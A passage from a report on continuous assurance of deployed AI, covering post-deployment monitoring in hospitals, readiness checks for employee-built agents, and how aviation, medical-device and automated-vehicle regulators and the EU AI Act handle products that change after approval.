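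Professional bodies can both certify and collect evidence. The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched two programmes in 2024. ARCH-AI recognises hospitals that have the infrastructure to use AI well, and Assess-AI is a registry of how imaging tools perform after installation. ARCH-AI had 22 member health systems with 965 facilities, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. Only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI at the time, with dozens more joining. Hospitals apparently find it easier to earn recognition than to supply data indefinitely. The Coalition for Health AI, an alliance that includes many academic hospitals, is adding similar monitoring to its own registry, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*.

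Audit and consulting firms sell assurance, so they benefit from demand for it. In Australia, for example, PwC answered the regulator's letter by recommending an "AI-native operating model" that includes continuous assurance. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that more than 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024 and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. These figures cover every kind of AI assurance, and independent firms account for a fairly small part of the market. DSIT thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year from 2024.

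### Whether they form a field

Auditors, software engineers, safety engineers and statisticians share the goal of continuous AI assurance, but they define it differently, publish in different places and seldom build on one another's results.

Definitions of continuous assurance differ. Minkkinen and colleagues meant a tool that helps auditors check an AI system against laws and standards. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) mean a recurring check that an AI agent is operationally ready, and they do not try to prove that its answers are correct. The phone company's assistant could pass this check, with its help pages reachable and its account tool responding, and still give a customer's address to a stranger.

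Practitioners are unsure about the basic terms too. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The first two included 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from outside government, and the third had 157 participants, including academics, independent evaluators and companies that deploy AI. One participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" Another asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

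Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements, along with excerpts from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring:

- functionality (whether the system still works as intended)
- operations (whether the service stays up)
- human factors (how people and the system affect each other)
- security
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale effects on people

Participants described gaps in all six. They lacked trusted guidelines for choosing methods and tools, agreed baselines, good sets of correct answers to test against, and clear places to report incidents. Some asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring products on sale. ETSI's specification came out after these workshops and fills part of the gap in methods.

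Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Researchers may therefore be neglecting human factors, which practitioners deal with every day. The comparison is rough because Rao and colleagues counted individual statements from the workshops but whole papers from the literature. Their report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not estimate how often those difficulties lead to failures.

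The research literature is just as scattered. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a systematic review from November 2026, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde looked for studies that turn principles such as fairness and accountability into working parts of machine-learning systems. They found 2,590 records in six databases and kept 29 studies. They added 11 more by following citations and four from the 2026 programmes of ten conferences, workshops and tracks, for a total of 44.

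Two of the researchers screened the papers, and they often disagreed about what belonged. At the full-text stage, their agreement on Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. This measure corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each reviewer wanted to keep one paper in ten, they would agree on 82% of papers by chance, because both would reject most papers. A kappa of 0.28 would raise that to 87%, but they would agree on only about one in five of the papers that at least one of them wanted to keep. They settled these disagreements by discussion, so another pair of reviewers could reasonably have ended up with a different set of studies.

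The 44 studies include the study of logging by Foalem and colleagues, but not the papers on continuous auditing by Minkkinen and colleagues, McGregor and Hostetler, and Waltersdorfer and colleagues. The search may have missed these papers, or the reviewers may have rejected them as too conceptual. Either way, a reader who relied on the review would miss much of the work that is specifically about continuous auditing.

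Training for AI assurance providers is at an early stage. The UK government's roadmap set out four actions: a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, a map of the information that assurance providers need from developers, and an innovation fund, which OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts at £11 million. *One year on* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, reports that a year later the consortium was working on a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and the map, while the fund was only then opening for applications. The sector employed more than 12,000 people but still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Customers therefore have no standard way to tell whether someone offering AI assurance is qualified.

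### How widely organisations do it

APRA's letter is the strongest evidence on regulated companies. In late 2025, the regulator examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds that were all adopting AI. They relied on one-time and sample-based checks, and few had continuous validation or monitoring that would reveal drift, bias or failed controls in time. Their governance also had gaps in monitoring AI after release, managing changes and retiring old systems.

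APRA found little evidence of terms in supplier contracts covering audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents. Without such terms, a bank may learn of a supplier's model change only from its own tests or customers' complaints.

APRA supervises the companies, so it could question them directly, which few outside researchers can do. However, it did not publish how many companies it examined or how many it meant by "few". It chose some of the largest and suggested that others may be at an earlier stage of adopting AI, so the group is not a representative sample of the industry.

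Similarly, Nirujan and colleagues cite a study of 53,925 open-source repositories in which developers adopted simple tools for recording experiments far more often than tools for detecting drift or checking a model after release. Recording tools help developers immediately, whereas monitoring often requires rebuilding the pipeline. Many public projects never run as a service and have nothing to monitor, so the gap is probably smaller among companies that run a service.

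Research is ahead of practice, but while many of the 44 studies propose designs or prototypes, fewer test them in realistic production settings or over long periods. The studies also pay relatively little attention to human oversight. Many acknowledge that people must review problems, but few explain who should do it or test whether such review works.

### Failures that monitoring has caught

The Mayo Clinic's algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week, and the team began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero. One maps nerve pathways in the brain. Someone had changed the description that accompanies the images, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until the team corrected the routing rules. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and a change in the clinic's technical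 systems had cut off its images. The team retired this algorithm because its original champion pointed to an alternative model already in use elsewhere.

Both algorithms had stopped running, which an accuracy test would not reveal. They normally ran about 29 and 32 times a week, too few for the drop to show in a chart of total runs. The team noticed because it received a separate weekly count for each algorithm.

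This method works less well for algorithms that people rarely need. The least-used one runs about three times a week. If those runs occur independently, the chance of a week with no runs is e⁻³, or about 5%, so the team should expect two or three such weeks a year even if nothing is wrong.

A sudden rise in use can also be a sign of a problem. The team noticed an unexpected jump in radiologists' responses to an algorithm that measures body composition. A new user who wanted a different algorithm's results had been responding to the body composition results by mistake. Because accepted results can enter a patient's record, the team clarified its training materials.

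People found other failures, including frequent crashes in an algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck. The specialists who correct its output often reported the crashes through fault tickets. When it failed, they had to outline the vessels from scratch, and the median time to finish a case rose from 19 to 44 minutes. This is one of the few measurements of the effect of a failure. It may overstate the effect, because scans that made the algorithm crash may also have been harder for people to outline.

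Cook and colleagues credit automated monitoring with finding problems earlier. This is plausible, but they did not compare the clinic with a similar one that had no monitoring, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their evidence is strongest for broken connections between systems, which are easy to count, and weaker for wrong answers, which a person still has to notice.

### Agreement is not accuracy

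ACR's registry addresses wrong answers more directly. For each scan, a participating hospital sends details of the image, the AI tool's result, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. A language model extracts the diagnosis from the report, and the registry compares it with the AI tool's result. ACR says hospitals receive their rates of agreement and disagreement, alongside national benchmarks and the rates of similar facilities. The registry covers findings such as bleeding in the brain, collapsed lungs and broken bones in the neck. Nirujan and colleagues describe this design but report no results from it.

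A disagreement can mean that the AI tool, the radiologist or the language model was wrong, so someone has to review the case. High agreement is also hard to interpret when most scans show no disease. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports on a study outside the registry, from the US hospital group Northwell Health. In 32,501 scans over 18 months, an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs agreed with the radiologists 97.8% of the time. The rate was 98.18% for negative scans and 93.75% for positive ones.

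Those three figures are consistent only if about nine in ten scans were negative. If "negative" refers to the radiologists' readings, a tool that called every scan negative would have agreed with the radiologists about 91% of the time while missing every clot. A hospital that tracks agreement therefore needs to track it separately for positive scans, where errors are most dangerous.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial at two hospital organisations in the UK's National Health Service. Researchers simulated real use by running two commercial AI tools on stored chest X-rays, and monitored the images, the tools' scores and the agreement between tools and people. Over three months, agreement stayed stable at one site and increased at the other. In live use, such an increase could mean that the tool was getting better or that radiologists had begun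 to defer to it. The trial showed that the service could run in two hospitals, but the service detected few drift events, so the trial provided little evidence of whether it catches dangerous changes.

### Checks for agents that employees build

Employees without engineering training can now assemble AI agents from ready-made parts. Levy and Berger began with one such agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company, where nobody could answer when asked how the company would detect a failure and who would be alerted.

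Their remedy is a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that an agent must meet before people rely on it. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, there are five:

- The source documents are reachable.
- Sample questions return current and relevant material.
- The agent's tools work and return the expected fields.
- The output has the required structure.
- The agent has a valid owner and someone to escalate problems to.

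Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor as a customised version of ChatGPT and tested it on six invented scenarios. In four, the evidence confirmed a fault, such as a missing document or an agent without an owner, and the auditor judged the agent not ready. In the other two, it correctly reported that the evidence was insufficient. This is useful because an auditor that guessed would give false assurance.

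Six correct results out of six are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. Levy and Berger also wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers. They did not measure how many real faults the auditor would find, how often it would raise false alarms or how quickly owners would fix problems. The prototype runs continuously only if someone connects it to a scheduler.

### What the tests can support

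The table sorts the evidence by what the researchers measured. It includes Paul and Nandy's comparison of their automated checks with expert audits.

| Study | Setting | What the researchers measured | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | 17 algorithms in daily hospital use | Runs, crashes, user responses and staff reports | Monitoring caught two real stoppages |
| Paul and Nandy | Two chatbot-like systems | Problems found and hours spent, against expert audits | Automated checks can match a manual audit for less work |
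| Northwell Health study | 32,501 scans from routine care | Agreement between the AI tool and radiologists | The tool usually matched radiologists, but the study did not test monitoring |
| *FAMOS* | Stored X-rays at two hospital organisations | Drift signals and agreement over three months | Hospitals can run such a service |
| Levy and Berger | Six invented scenarios | Whether the auditor gave the expected finding | Such an auditor is feasible |

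None of these results measures how many injuries, wrong decisions or losses continuous assurance prevented. Older practices offer little evidence either, because Vasarhelyi's work on accounts and the cloud certification trials that Lins and colleagues reported do not show how many failures a yearly audit would have missed.

Prevented harm is hard to count because when a warning works, the harm it predicted doesn't happen. Nirujan and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. If doctors act on the prediction and the patient recovers, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Leaving some patients untreated to check the model would usually be unethical. A hospital group could more easily test the monitoring itself, by introducing it at different sites on randomly chosen dates and comparing how long serious faults lasted before and after.

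### Costs, skills and ignored alarms

Practitioners often mention cost but seldom measure it. Participants in the NIST workshops spoke of "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", especially for long agent tasks and checks that need a person, but gave no figures. The most concrete figure comes from Paul and Nandy's chatbot audit, which took 18 hours, but this covers one audit, not a year of repeated checks. Levy and Berger point out that more frequent checks find faults sooner but cost more and produce more noise, and they suggest reserving strict checks for agents that do important work.

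A shortage of skills is another constraint. APRA found that many internal audit and risk departments lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and AI-written code, so their checks often came after the systems were in use. In Britain, the government's roadmap identified skills shortages as a challenge, along with quality, access to information and the pace of change, according to the accountants' professional body ICAEW. Neither the Australian letter nor these British sources include a figure for the shortage of qualified people.

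Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, concludes from the Australian findings that a company that cannot competently assess an AI system once cannot design software to assess it every day. Brown therefore wants an independent professional to examine the monitoring system before anyone relies on its results. Brown runs a firm that sells such reviews, but the reasoning holds regardless, because a faulty monitor can report favourable results indefinitely. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges gave different verdicts when researchers reordered equivalent examples. An update to the judge's model can likewise make the independent review out of date, so the review needs its own triggers for reassessment.

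Even a sound monitor is useless if people ignore it. Nirujan and colleagues, citing a study by Leest and colleagues, report that badly calibrated monitors produce many alarms with little guidance on what to do, and that some teams then ignore the monitors or switch them off. Their review gives no figure for how often this happens. Participants in the NIST workshops raised a related problem with user surveys. Most people ignore pop-up questions, and those who answer tend to be unhappy, so the feedback makes a system look worse than it is.

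The Mayo team's software emails technical staff at once about crashes or high memory use, while people check weekly for slower changes in usage and in the images. This schedule should reduce interruptions, but staff may notice some faults up to a week late.

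## How do aviation, medicine and road transport certify products that change?

Aviation, medicine and road transport certify products that change by approving a first version and attaching duties to that approval for as long as the product is in use. The maker must monitor the product in service, report failures and submit important changes for reassessment. A public authority can restrict the product or take it out of use. All three fields did this before the EU's AI Act imposed similar duties for high-risk AI systems.

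Aviation, medicine and road transport differ most in how they treat changes. Aviation authorities classify each change by importance when it arises. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of updates in advance. The new rules for automated vehicles rely heavily on the manufacturer's own safety management system, which outsiders audit.

### Aircraft

An aircraft maker first needs a type certificate, in which an authority confirms that the design meets safety requirements. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Each aircraft built to the design then gets its own certificate of airworthiness.

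Continuing airworthiness is the work that keeps each aircraft safe after that. Airlines inspect and repair their aircraft under an approved maintenance programme. Manufacturers collect reports of failures, and European rules require them to report a possible unsafe condition to EASA within 72 hours of identifying it. If other aircraft of the same type could have the fault, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying.

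Engineers can often calculate how long an inspection remains good evidence. Suppose tests show that a crack in a wing fitting takes 6,000 flights to grow from the smallest size a mechanic can find to a dangerous one. Inspecting the fitting every 3,000 flights gives mechanics two chances to find the crack in time. If each inspection finds 90% of such cracks, and the two are independent, both will miss 1% of them. The interval depends on a measured rate of crack growth, and nobody has a comparable measurement of how quickly evidence about AI systems goes out of date.

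Aviation rules divide design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and every other change is major. In Europe, an approved design organisation can classify its own changes and approve the minor ones, while major ones normally go to EASA. The company that wants a change therefore usually determines, by classifying it, whether an outsider examines it.

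A change can also become larger after it has been assessed. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 by amending a type certificate from 1967. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Dominic Gates of the *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA assumed a movement of at most 0.6 degrees, and that Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, so the analysis described a weaker system than the one airlines flew.

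In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software and a 737 MAX crashed. The FAA responded within days with a directive on how pilots should react. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346, and authorities worldwide grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had redesigned the software. The reporting system worked quickly after the first crash, but the directive was not enough to prevent the second.

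### Software tools and the burden of proof

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, defines five levels based on how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, engineers must be able to trace every requirement down to the code and the tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement explains counts against the applicant even if it works, as Zietsman (2026) describes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*.

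Engineers use other software to do much of this checking, such as tools that record which lines of code the tests have run. A faulty tool could let faulty code through, so before engineers rely on a tool in place of a check they would otherwise make, they must qualify it by showing that it works dependably. The companion standard DO-330 covers tool qualification, and Zietsman sets out when a qualification lapses.

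| What happens to the tool | What the engineers must do |
|---|---|
| They reuse the same version in the same environment, with the same requirements, records and qualification level | Nothing |
| They move the same version to a new operating system | Show that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply, or requalify it |
| They install a new version | Analyse the effects of the change and requalify the parts it affects |

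A change's effect on what the engineers rely on matters more than its size. For example, changing one line in how the tool counts skipped code affects the evidence, but redesigning a menu does not.

DO-330 is useful beyond aviation because a qualification lapses after a change unless the applicant shows that the change doesn't matter. With Srivastava's R-BED, bad evidence can stay in force if someone forgets to list a dependency. DO-330 makes more work for engineers, but if they forget something, they lose time rather than compromise safety.

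The phone company could treat the language model that grades its transcripts as a tool of this kind and requalify it after every update before relying on its grades. This works only if the company knows when the model has been updated.

Zietsman would extend the rule to the documents that instruct an AI system, such as prompts. Each document would state which events end its validity, when it expires even if none of them occurs, and who must review it. Zietsman reasons, correctly, that people can check a prompt because its text is fixed, even though the model's replies vary. But a model can ignore a complete and up-to-date prompt, so a reviewed prompt would still need supporting test results.

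### Machine learning in aviation

DO-178C fits machine learning badly because it requires developers to trace code to requirements. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data and its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody writes these weights by hand, and no engineer can trace a particular one to a requirement. EASA accepted in its studies of neural networks that the link between requirement and implementation becomes statistical.

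Traditional aircraft development follows a V shape, in which each design step on the way down has a matching test on the way up. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes EASA's W-shaped extension, which adds a parallel branch for preparing data and for training and validating the model, and continues assurance through monitoring in operation. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which engineers train before release, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use and needs additional oversight while it runs.

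Aviation's detailed rules for AI are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the AI Act. They cover Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). This proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). ED-324, the industry standard for machine learning in aviation, had a target date of December 2026.

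Aviation guidance on AI is weakest for the period after release. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. EASA explains how to document a training dataset, but does not yet specify how much drift in service should require a model to be approved again.

### Medical devices

The FDA normally expects a new application when a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the device uses a machine-learning model, every substantial retraining could require a new application, and the maker might keep an outdated model in service to avoid waiting for review.

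A predetermined change control plan removes this obstacle. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the updates the maker intends, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Updates that follow the plan need no new application, but the maker has to document them. Zietsman calls this the closest any sector comes to a rule that states in advance when approval lapses.

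A hypothetical program flags possible bleeding in brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model on new images and to add new brands of scanner. The protocol sets aside 400 scans with bleeding and 800 without, which the developers may not use for training. The maker may release a new version only if the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of bleeds that version finds is at least 90%, both overall and for each brand of scanner, and false alarms do not rise.

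The maker retrains the model, which then finds 380 of the 400 bleeds, or 95%, with a lower bound of about 93%, so the overall result passes. But 60 of the 400 scans came from a scanner brand that the maker wants to add, and the model found only 52 of those bleeds, or 87%, with a lower bound of about 77%. The plan allows this kind of update, and the update would have passed a protocol that tested only the total. But it failed this protocol, so the maker may not release it for the new scanners.

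If the maker wants the same software to flag blocked arteries too, or to clear scans without a radiologist, the maker must submit a new application. Either change alters what the device is for, so the plan cannot cover it, however well the new version performs.

A plan also has to limit how many times the maker can try to pass the test. Otherwise a substandard version may eventually pass by luck, especially if the maker reuses the same 1,200 scans.

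The plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the software, not changes in the hospital. It requires nothing if a hospital buys new scanners or starts admitting younger patients. Such a plan would also not cover the Mayo Clinic's routing fault. Someone has to monitor the device in use to catch problems like these.

Most AI devices reached the market without a change control plan. The FDA accepted an early plan in 2020, for software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, but it did not finalise its guidance on such plans until late 2024, when it had already authorised about 950 AI devices.

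Follow-up of AI medical devices after release looks limited. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the approval documents of 692 devices and found that only 9.0% contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. Some makers may run studies that these documents omit, so the true share could be higher, but a hospital choosing a device would not learn of those studies from the documents.

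Makers must also report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports for about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety.

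A database of this kind suits devices that fail visibly. When an infusion pump stops, staff notice and know which machine failed. If imaging software misses a bleed, the scan stays in its normal place in the queue. The radiologist may find the bleed an hour later without suspecting a software error, or miss it too, in which case the record shows a radiologist's mistake. Hospitals that check more carefully also file more reports, so a low count can mean either that the device is safe or that the hospital is missing its errors.

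### Automated vehicles

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of road vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government enforces the rules afterwards.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles that drive in a defined area, along a fixed route or in a car park. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 lifted the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking makers can sell, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

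The maker must show that its system is no riskier than a human driver in the same kind of service, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety. The authority spot-checks the maker's documents and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. Testers also feed the vehicle false signals to see how it responds to a broken part. Simulations can support the maker's case, but they can't replace the physical tests.

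The maker also needs a certificate for its safety management system, meaning its methods for designing, testing, updating and monitoring the vehicles. The authority audits these methods, and the certificate lasts three years at most. Between the authority's audits, independent auditors inside the company must check that staff follow the methods, for example every two years. The authority can check at any time, and it must withdraw the certificate if it finds major faults that the maker does not address immediately. A maker that loses the certificate can also lose the approval of every vehicle type that depends on it, so careless monitoring of one model can lead to other models losing their approval.

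The maker must notify authorities without delay of any collision in which someone needs medical help, an airbag inflates or damage exceeds a set level. It has a month to report serious problems that it has to fix, such as a vehicle driving outside the conditions it was designed for. Every year it must report on safety in service, with rates per hour or per kilometre, and show that performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before launch.

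The reporting rules do not define "consistent". Suppose a maker's approval rests on a rate of one serious collision per million kilometres. In its first year the fleet drives two million kilometres and has five such collisions, when the approved rate predicts two. If the approved rate were right, five or more would happen by chance about 5% of the time. One authority might attribute the excess to bad luck while another reopened the approval. A maker could remove the doubt by choosing a statistical test before launch, such as an e-process, and reporting its value each year.

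New UN rules will extend much of this to other countries. On 24 June 2026, governments adopted UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China. According to the United Nations (2026), countries had six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, and it fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore not yet in force in early December. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that UN officials expected it to take effect in January 2027.

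Both texts centre on a safety case. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft sets no numerical performance threshold.

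*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) gives the standard as a "competent and careful human driver". This should be harder to meet than the average human crash rate, which includes drunk and reckless drivers. It is also harder to measure, since nobody publishes the crash rate of careful drivers alone. A fleet that slightly beat the average might still fall short, and the authority would have to judge whether it did.

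According to Sandhu and colleagues, vehicles must also record safety data, and makers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit yearly performance figures. Makers must be able to switch off the automated driving remotely and keep it off until someone restores authorisation. The requirements also assume that the software does not learn while driving. This keeps approval manageable, because every car with the same software version should behave by the same rules.

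Retraining at the factory remains possible, but its effects are harder to test in "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into driving. With separate modules, a maker can retrain the part that recognises traffic lights and concentrate its tests there, whereas retraining a single network can alter any of its behaviour. Japan's summary of views from governments and industry, published by GlobalAutoRegs, concludes that Regulation 185 generally suits end-to-end systems and that they need no special treatment. That seems reasonable for the safety case, which can rest on tests of the whole vehicle, but the maker will then have to repeat those tests more fully after each retraining.

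The United States has no federal approval for automated driving, and the UN text binds it only if the government brings it into national law, according to the road safety agency NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA instead orders companies to report certain crashes within five days of learning about them, and other crashes involving fully automated systems monthly. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so its published totals may count some crashes more than once. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven.

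States can add their own permits. California's rules of April 2026 require a safety case and 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. These miles can reveal an immature system but are too few to prove safety, since even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would only show a rate below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human figure that Waymo uses. Automotive Fleet reports that the state can also restrict or suspend permits, for example when vehicles enter an area closed for an emergency. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise adds authorisation, operator licences and oversight in use to vehicle approval, according to Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*.

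An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 showed how much such oversight depends on the company's honesty. A Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had sent federal investigators a false report, which left out the dragging even though Cruise had camera footage of it.

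### The regimes compared

| | Aircraft | US medical devices with a change plan | Automated vehicles under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The design, the maintenance programme and the test for a major change | The permitted updates, the test protocol and the pass marks | The driving conditions, the safety case and the maker's methods for managing safety |
| What reopens approval | A major change or an unsafe condition | An update outside the plan, or a change to the plan itself | A change that affects the approval, an expired or withdrawn certificate, or poor results in service |
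| Who holds the data | Airlines hold flight and maintenance records, and makers receive failure reports | Makers hold the test results, and hospitals hold the scans and outcomes | Makers hold the fleet data, and authorities can request it |
| Who can stop the product | The aviation authority, for a whole type at once | Usually the maker, through a recall, though the FDA can order one | The approval authority |

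In all three regimes, the maker or operator produces most of the evidence and the authority sees only a selection of it. Aviation has the best protection against selective reporting, because accident investigators can take the flight recorders and airlines have their own reasons to report a maker's faults. A hospital has less to gain from reporting faults in an AI tool, and a robotaxi company often owns the cars and holds the evidence about them.

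### What depends on slow change or visible failures

Scheduled inspection works in aviation because metal wears gradually and engineers have measured how fast. Vehicle makers' certificates last three years on the similar assumption that organisations usually change their methods slowly. Neither schedule would suit hosted language models, which can change between reviews without notice.

Sorting changes into minor and major also works only when changes are few and easy to judge from documents. An engineer can estimate a new bracket's effect on the wing from a drawing, but nobody can reliably tell by inspection that a retrained model, or one new sentence in the phone company's prompt, has no appreciable effect. The company would have to run its leak tests before classifying the change, so the classification would save little work.

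Failure reporting depends on people noticing failures. An inflated airbag or a burst tyre attracts attention, but a leaked address usually doesn't. If the phone company adopted the EU's rule of reporting every serious event without delay, it could truthfully report none for a year while its assistant leaked addresses every day. A duty to report leaks would achieve little unless the company first searched for them by reading a random sample of replies.

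Other features transfer more easily. DO-330's default of rejecting old evidence works however fast a product changes, provided the user can tell which version is running. Remote switch-off is easier for the phone company than for a car maker, because the phone company's assistant runs on servers and no passenger is travelling when it is switched off.

The advance plan is the best match for frequent updates, because the FDA judges the procedure once and the maker can then reuse it. But the plan needs a narrow task with answers experts can check. The phone company could write one for its assistant that allows new model versions if they complete 598 test conversations without a leak and withstand staged attacks. The plan would exclude new powers such as issuing refunds. It would cover the leak claim well but the assistant's general advice badly, because nobody can list in advance everything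 customers might ask.

The plan also assumes the old version remains available if the new one fails the test. A device maker can leave its current model in every hospital for another six months. If the phone company's supplier switches off the old model on a fixed date and the replacement fails the test, the company has to find another model or take the assistant offline.

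## Can continuous assurance replace the certification of AI systems?

Continuous assurance cannot yet replace the certification of AI systems. Certifiers can use it to decide when to examine a system again, but someone still has to approve the system before release and judge whether the measurements are sound. In the EU, many high-risk systems will have no outside certificate to replace, because the AI Act will let providers assess their own systems.

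### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it and supplies or uses it under its own name) must show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that choose job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

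The type of system determines who carries out the conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, describes the procedures. For education, employment, law enforcement and most other listed uses, the provider assesses its own system without any outside organisation. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, a testing or certification organisation appointed by a national authority. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the law on that product.

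If the phone company built its own AI system to check customers' credit, it would therefore assess that system itself. Its support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require a conformity assessment for it.

Only AI systems assessed by a notified body receive certificates. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for listed uses. Biometric systems are currently the only listed use that notified bodies assess, so the four-year limit applies only to them. A provider can ask for an extension, but *Article 44* requires a reassessment first.

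Jacobs and colleagues found that some procedures for assessing products did not require anyone to audit the manufacturer's quality management, including its monitoring after release. The European Union closed much of this gap in its July amendment, after they had finished their article. Assessments of AI in these products must now cover quality management, with periodic audits afterwards. Manufacturers can still avoid an outside assessment if the product's own law allows it and they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

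### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act).

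The Act's preamble sets a lower threshold for reassessment. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, an AI system counts as new and needs a new assessment after any change that *may* affect its compliance, such as a new operating system. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them, so it is unclear how much doubt about compliance is enough to require reassessment.

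In the EU, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the initial assessment. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work similarly, but the FDA reviews each plan before accepting it. In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool would approve its own plan.

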